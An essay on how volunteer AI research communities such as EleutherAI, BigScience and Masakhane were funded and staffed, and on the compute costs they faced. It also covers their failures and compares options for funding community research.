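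EleutherAI nearly collapsed in the spring and summer of 2022, a period it calls its "identity crisis". Leahy and Black left to found Conjecture, an AI safety company, and Gao joined OpenAI. The start-up Stability AI hired most of the members with image-generation experience. As the server got quieter, the remaining members had less reason to work there. Stella Biderman, who led the recovery, decided that the group could not keep people if it taught them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but did not pay them.

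EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023. Two years later it had an annual budget of under $3 million and support from Open Philanthropy, the Omidyar Network, Hugging Face and Stability AI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The article reports that Biderman had turned down an unnamed venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million, over 30 times the institute's annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status. Foundations had already told Biderman they feared EleutherAI would "pull an OpenAI" and turn into a business, and accepting the offer would have confirmed that fear.

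By the time EleutherAI reorganised, other groups had released models as large as GPT-3, including BLOOM, which several EleutherAI members had helped build.

### BigScience and the French supercomputer

BigScience began with talks between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and the people in charge of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. BigScience applied for 5 million GPU-hours in February 2021. Over 1,200 people eventually registered and formed 30 working groups, on subjects from data collection to law. They gathered 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and trained a model with 176 billion parameters.

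*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that training took about three and a half months on 384 GPUs. One or two GPUs failed each week, and spare machines took over. The final run used 1.08 million GPU-hours, worth about $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. ITPro Today's *Meet BLOOM* values the whole compute grant at $3 million. In *Training cost estimate*, a contributor with the username teven proposed lowering the project's own estimate from $7–15 million to $2–5 million, including preliminary experiments.

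*Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, from the French national research agency CNRS, gives 5 million hours of computing time for the training alone. That figure matches the application and is probably the allowance for the whole project. Le Scao and colleagues attribute only about 37% of the project's computing emissions to the final run. If emissions are roughly proportional to computing, a community that budgeted only for its final run would need nearly three times as much computing as it had planned.

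Press accounts usually credit BLOOM to about a thousand researchers, but in *BigScience* (2022), Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work to only 365 people. The BigScience project was also less grassroots than EleutherAI. Its chat server was invitation-only, and *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, classes it as a grassroots project with a company sponsor. Hugging Face provided two programme managers, one of them full-time, and often assigned its own staff to help meet deadlines. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the volunteers would have achieved as much without this help.

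The organisers admit that a much smaller group could have trained a multilingual model. They included more people because they wanted lawyers, social scientists and speakers of many languages to influence the model. The larger group made planning harder, but the project led to at least 16 papers and several follow-up projects.

BLOOM itself was a mixed success. On a set of English tests, it generally did worse than OPT, a Meta model of the same size, when given only instructions, but it matched or beat OPT when given one worked example. On most of these tests, though, the average scores were close to what guessing would produce, so the comparison is weak evidence about either model.

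The project was unlucky in its timing too. While BLOOM was training, DeepMind published research suggesting that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens for each parameter. BLOOM was trained on about two. The team added some repeated text but had limited time on the supercomputer. GPT-NeoX-20B had got the ratio about right by accident, because the EleutherAI volunteers noticed that their model was still improving and kept training it.

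BLOOM's translation results are more informative. The table compares BLOOM with M2M, a Meta model built only for translation, on a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with a human translation.

| Translation | BLOOM | M2M |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| French to English | 45.6 | 37.2 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to Yoruba | 2.6 | 2.2 |
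| Yoruba to English | 4.1 | 4.2 |

Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, but both models performed very poorly in it. BLOOM's training data included twenty African languages, but together they made up well under 1% of the text. A general multilingual project can therefore include a language without doing much for its speakers.

### Masakhane and African languages

Masakhane ("we build together" in isiZulu) is a community of researchers who work on African languages. It began in 2019. Volunteers wrote a short program that trained a basic translation system on a free online GPU, and newcomers could run it on their own language by changing a few lines. Speakers who couldn't program helped by translating text or judging its translations. In 2020 Wilhelmina Nekoto and dozens of co-authors published translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, with human evaluations for about a third of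 them.

Small grants helped the wider field at about the same time. Shawe-Taylor and Orlič, who helped run the AI4D Africa network, describe awards of $5,000 to $8,000 for projects such as a dataset or a crop-disease tool. A fellowship produced 30 African-language datasets covering 22 countries. The budget for all of this was 500,000 Canadian dollars over three years, less than one small NSF computing grant. This looks like very good value, although the account comes from the organisers. The budget also leaves out much of the real cost, which participants bore by working for little or no pay.

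With help from the same organisers, Masakhane set up a research foundation in Nairobi in 2022. The foundation is the base for the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which opened in April 2025 and gives grants. The Hub made four awards among 93 shortlisted applicants in its first call, according to The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap*.

A later programme, LINGUA Africa, was much larger. According to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Launches LINGUA Africa to Fund African Language AI* (2026), the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm joined the Hub in offering cash grants of $50,000 to $250,000 and cloud credits of up to $400,000. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa. Twenty-six applications succeeded, about 3% of the total. The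 grantees listed in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* include a Tanzanian college building an open sign-language dataset and a Nigerian group adapting speech recognition to dialects of Hausa.

Chenai Chair, who leads the Hub, has been openly suspicious of the sudden interest in African languages. In an interview with the AI Now Institute (2026), Chair recalled that people used to laugh at the idea of African-language AI, and advised anyone wondering why this had changed to "follow the money". Companies now see new markets. Chair also worried that local people would supply the data while others built the products, and that governments could use language tools for surveillance. Some older speakers don't want outsiders to digitise their language, and Chair thinks projects must respect their refusal.

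Microsoft and Google both sell AI products, so this criticism applies to two of the Hub's funders. Many of the LINGUA Africa projects will publish their data openly, which lets companies train on it too. Even if all 26 winners received the largest cash grant, the total would be $6.5 million, a small price for speech and text in more than 50 languages and dialects. But a commercial motive doesn't make a medical dataset in Luganda less useful to a Ugandan clinic. Chair later welcomed the programme as "much needed resourcing", which is consistent with wanting better terms rather than opposing the funding.

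### How much computing power African researchers have

The most quoted figure is that only 5% of AI practitioners in Africa have the computing power they need. The United Nations Development Programme published it in 2024, based on a survey of people who use Zindi, an African website for data science competitions. Many of these users may be students or hobbyists, and the figure depends on what each person thinks they need. It is reasonable evidence of a shortage but a poor estimate of how many African researchers lack GPUs.

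The same agency put the price of a GPU in Kenya at 75% of the country's annual economic output per person. Kenya's output per person was about $2,000 at the time, so the GPU must have cost about $1,500, the price of a good gaming card. A data-centre chip such as the H100 costs well over ten times as much, so the 75% figure understates the cost of hardware for research on large models.

At the prices Khandelwal and colleagues reported, LINGUA Africa's largest cash grant would pay for a machine with eight A100 chips but leave little for staff. Its largest award of cloud credits would keep about 23 GPUs running for a year at $2 per GPU-hour, although cloud companies often charge more.

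A language project may need computing less than it needs money to pay people to record, transcribe and check speech. Some LINGUA Africa winners receive only computing support, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub, and they can't use computing credits to pay for that work.

### Who uses the work

EleutherAI's most useful product may be its Evaluation Harness, software that runs different language models through the same tests in the same way. This consistency matters because small choices in how a test is run can greatly change a score. On one multiple-choice test, researchers can score a model on the letter of the right answer or on its wording. EleutherAI found that switching from letters to words could raise a score by about as much as making the model 26 times larger.

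Other researchers use these tools. BigScience chose BLOOM's design partly by running smaller models through 29 tests from the Evaluation Harness, and Meta trained OPT partly on the Pile. Khandelwal and colleagues used a model from Pythia in their study of academic hardware. EleutherAI released the Pythia family for studying how models change during training. EleutherAI researchers also co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, the study that removed text related to biological weapons from training data.

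EleutherAI reports more than 100 million downloads of its models and over 200 papers. Downloads are a weak measure, since an automated program may fetch the same file thousands of times, but the examples are stronger evidence.

Offering research materials is not enough to get people to use them. EleutherAI offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but no one made a serious request. When it released the Pythia models with such copies already available, two papers cited them within a week. Easier access probably explains some of the difference, but researchers could also run the smaller Pythia models on ordinary equipment.

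There is less evidence about the African datasets. Shawe-Taylor and Orlič mention a Wikimedia research award for Nekoto and colleagues' paper, and several million dollars of later funding from other donors. These suggest that judges and funders valued the work, but they don't show how many people have a better translator or voice assistant because of it, which a funder could measure fairly cheaply.

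Volunteer groups also give people without credentials a way into research. Phang and colleagues report that some newcomers with no research background were leading projects or making major contributions within weeks. Shivanshu Purohit, an early volunteer, found a first stable job partly through friends at EleutherAI and in 2023 became one of the three people running the institute. These accounts come from people who stayed, and nobody seems to have tracked the much larger number who joined EleutherAI's server and then stopped participating.

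### How volunteer groups fail

The most common problem is that people get tired or busy. Phang and colleagues describe members who signed up enthusiastically, then delivered work late or not at all. EleutherAI concluded in 2023 that most contributors could not keep doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour job. Volunteers neglect dull tasks first, and the crashes during the GPT-NeoX-20B run showed that some of those tasks are essential.

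Success makes it harder for volunteer groups to keep their members, because it brings them to the attention of employers. Even after EleutherAI began to pay salaries, staff who left for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tripled or quadrupled their pay. The move is good for them, and they may do valuable work in their new jobs, but the group has to replace them and the companies pay nothing towards the training.

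Donated computing can also arrive late or end while a group still needs it. CoreWeave kept its promise to EleutherAI, but the chips arrived late. Stability AI gave critical support during the group's recovery in 2022, but was in financial trouble within two years. Volunteer groups usually have no contract obliging a donor to continue and no savings to rent GPUs if the donor stops.

Neither EleutherAI nor Masakhane had lawyers at first, and both ran into copyright problems. The Pile included nearly 200,000 books copied without permission, and that part went offline in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Masakhane's early translation systems relied heavily on publications by the Jehovah's Witnesses, which exist in hundreds of languages. The publisher's terms did not allow this use, and Masakhane failed to get permission. EleutherAI has since helped build the Common Pile,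 a collection of openly licensed text.

Groups that work in public risk having another laboratory see an unfinished idea and publish it first, as Phang and colleagues complain. Members may also discuss something dangerous before anyone has considered whether they should. EleutherAI reviewed its major releases for such dangers but relied on social norms to limit what members discussed, a weak safeguard on a server that anyone can join.

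Grants tend to pay for new work rather than maintenance. A dataset needs someone to correct errors, answer questions and keep it online, and Chair asks what happens to African datasets when a project's funding ends. Software needs even more maintenance. When EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B, a fault in one of the group's programs made the model look worse than it was. The volunteers corrected their results, but people kept asking why the model was so disappointing.

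### Five ways to pay for community research

A funder with $3 million could give 400 micro-grants of $7,500 each, cover EleutherAI's budget for about a year, or pay for BLOOM's computing, and each option would help different people.

Micro-grants suit a group with a clear, small project and very little money. They are quick to award, and a failed project costs the funder little. Shawe-Taylor and Orlič argue that they work best when a larger programme connects them, so that thirty small datasets combine into something useful. But $7,500 won't support anyone for long in most places, so micro-grants don't solve volunteer burnout.

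Many volunteer groups can't accept even a small grant because they aren't legal entities. In an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship, a host organisation can receive the money for them, sign contracts and keep accounts, usually for a fee. EleutherAI now does this for other groups, and its *Building the Global Research Community* reports over $1 million passed on to community projects. Hugging Face hosted BigScience, but BigScience had no legal entity of its own and no way to pay contributors or buy data licences. The drawback is that hosts choose whom to help, so small groups may come to depend on their approval.

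Shared computing is the only practical way for most communities to train a large model, and national computers can provide it free of charge. However, free computing does not cover anyone's living costs. BigScience worked because Hugging Face paid staff to organise the volunteers, so a public computing centre that wants to support community projects should expect to pay for a coordinator as well.

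It is harder to raise money for paid maintainers because their work produces few announcements. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already pays people to maintain widely used open-source software, and the same approach would suit the Evaluation Harness or an important speech dataset. One salary could save thousands of researchers from finding the same faults separately. Public donations are unlikely to be enough. Masakhane has more than 2,000 members, according to Acumen, but a fundraising page for it that suggests gifts of $5 or $100 a month lists three contributors.

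Investors sometimes give grants too. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz began supporting developers of open-source AI with what it called grants rather than investments. One of the first went to the creators of vLLM, a program from Berkeley that runs language models efficiently. In January 2026 the firm helped lead a $150 million investment in the company they had founded. The grant came with no obligation to sell a stake, and the software is still available to the public. But a grant programme that also helps a firm find investments will tend to favour tools with many potential customers over work with almost none, such as a dataset for Tjwao, an endangered language of Zimbabwe that one LINGUA Africa project covers.

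### What changes when the money arrives

Some people worry that salaries and application forms will ruin what made these communities productive. BigScience offers some support for this. Because it was informal, company employees could join without asking their managers to approve a partnership, and Akiki and colleagues think that requiring approval would have dampened enthusiasm. But the lack of a legal entity put off companies with cautious lawyers. When the organisers surveyed participants at the end, only 24 replied, but many of them wanted more funding and firmer direction.

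EleutherAI has kept much of its old character since it became an institute. It has 15 full- and part-time staff, still works mainly on its public server, and makes little distinction there between employees and volunteers. But it has become less welcoming to beginners. The group once let newcomers lead projects. It now asks people who want to learn about AI research to mostly watch, and runs a five-week summer programme for those with little experience. Formal funding may have caused this change, but the huge growth of public interest in AI after ChatGPT may have too, since it would have overwhelmed an entirely open server.

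Its research also shifted from building models towards studying how they work and making them safe. Open Philanthropy favours that kind of research, but it probably picked a group that already shared its interests rather than causing the shift. In 2021, before the institute existed, the volunteers had already described safety as a main reason for their work, and they stopped building the largest models once others were releasing them. Communities whose interests no funder shares are harder to see, because they may never hire anyone.

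Masakhane began because no one would pay for African-language research, and it now runs a competition that rejects about 97% of applicants. The winners of LINGUA Africa include the World Health Organization and a fundraising partner of the World Food Programme, which have professional staff to write proposals. They may well reach more patients and farmers than a volunteer group could. But if the Hub wants to keep supporting people like its founders, it could reserve some of the money for groups that have never had a grant and accept applications of a page or two from them.
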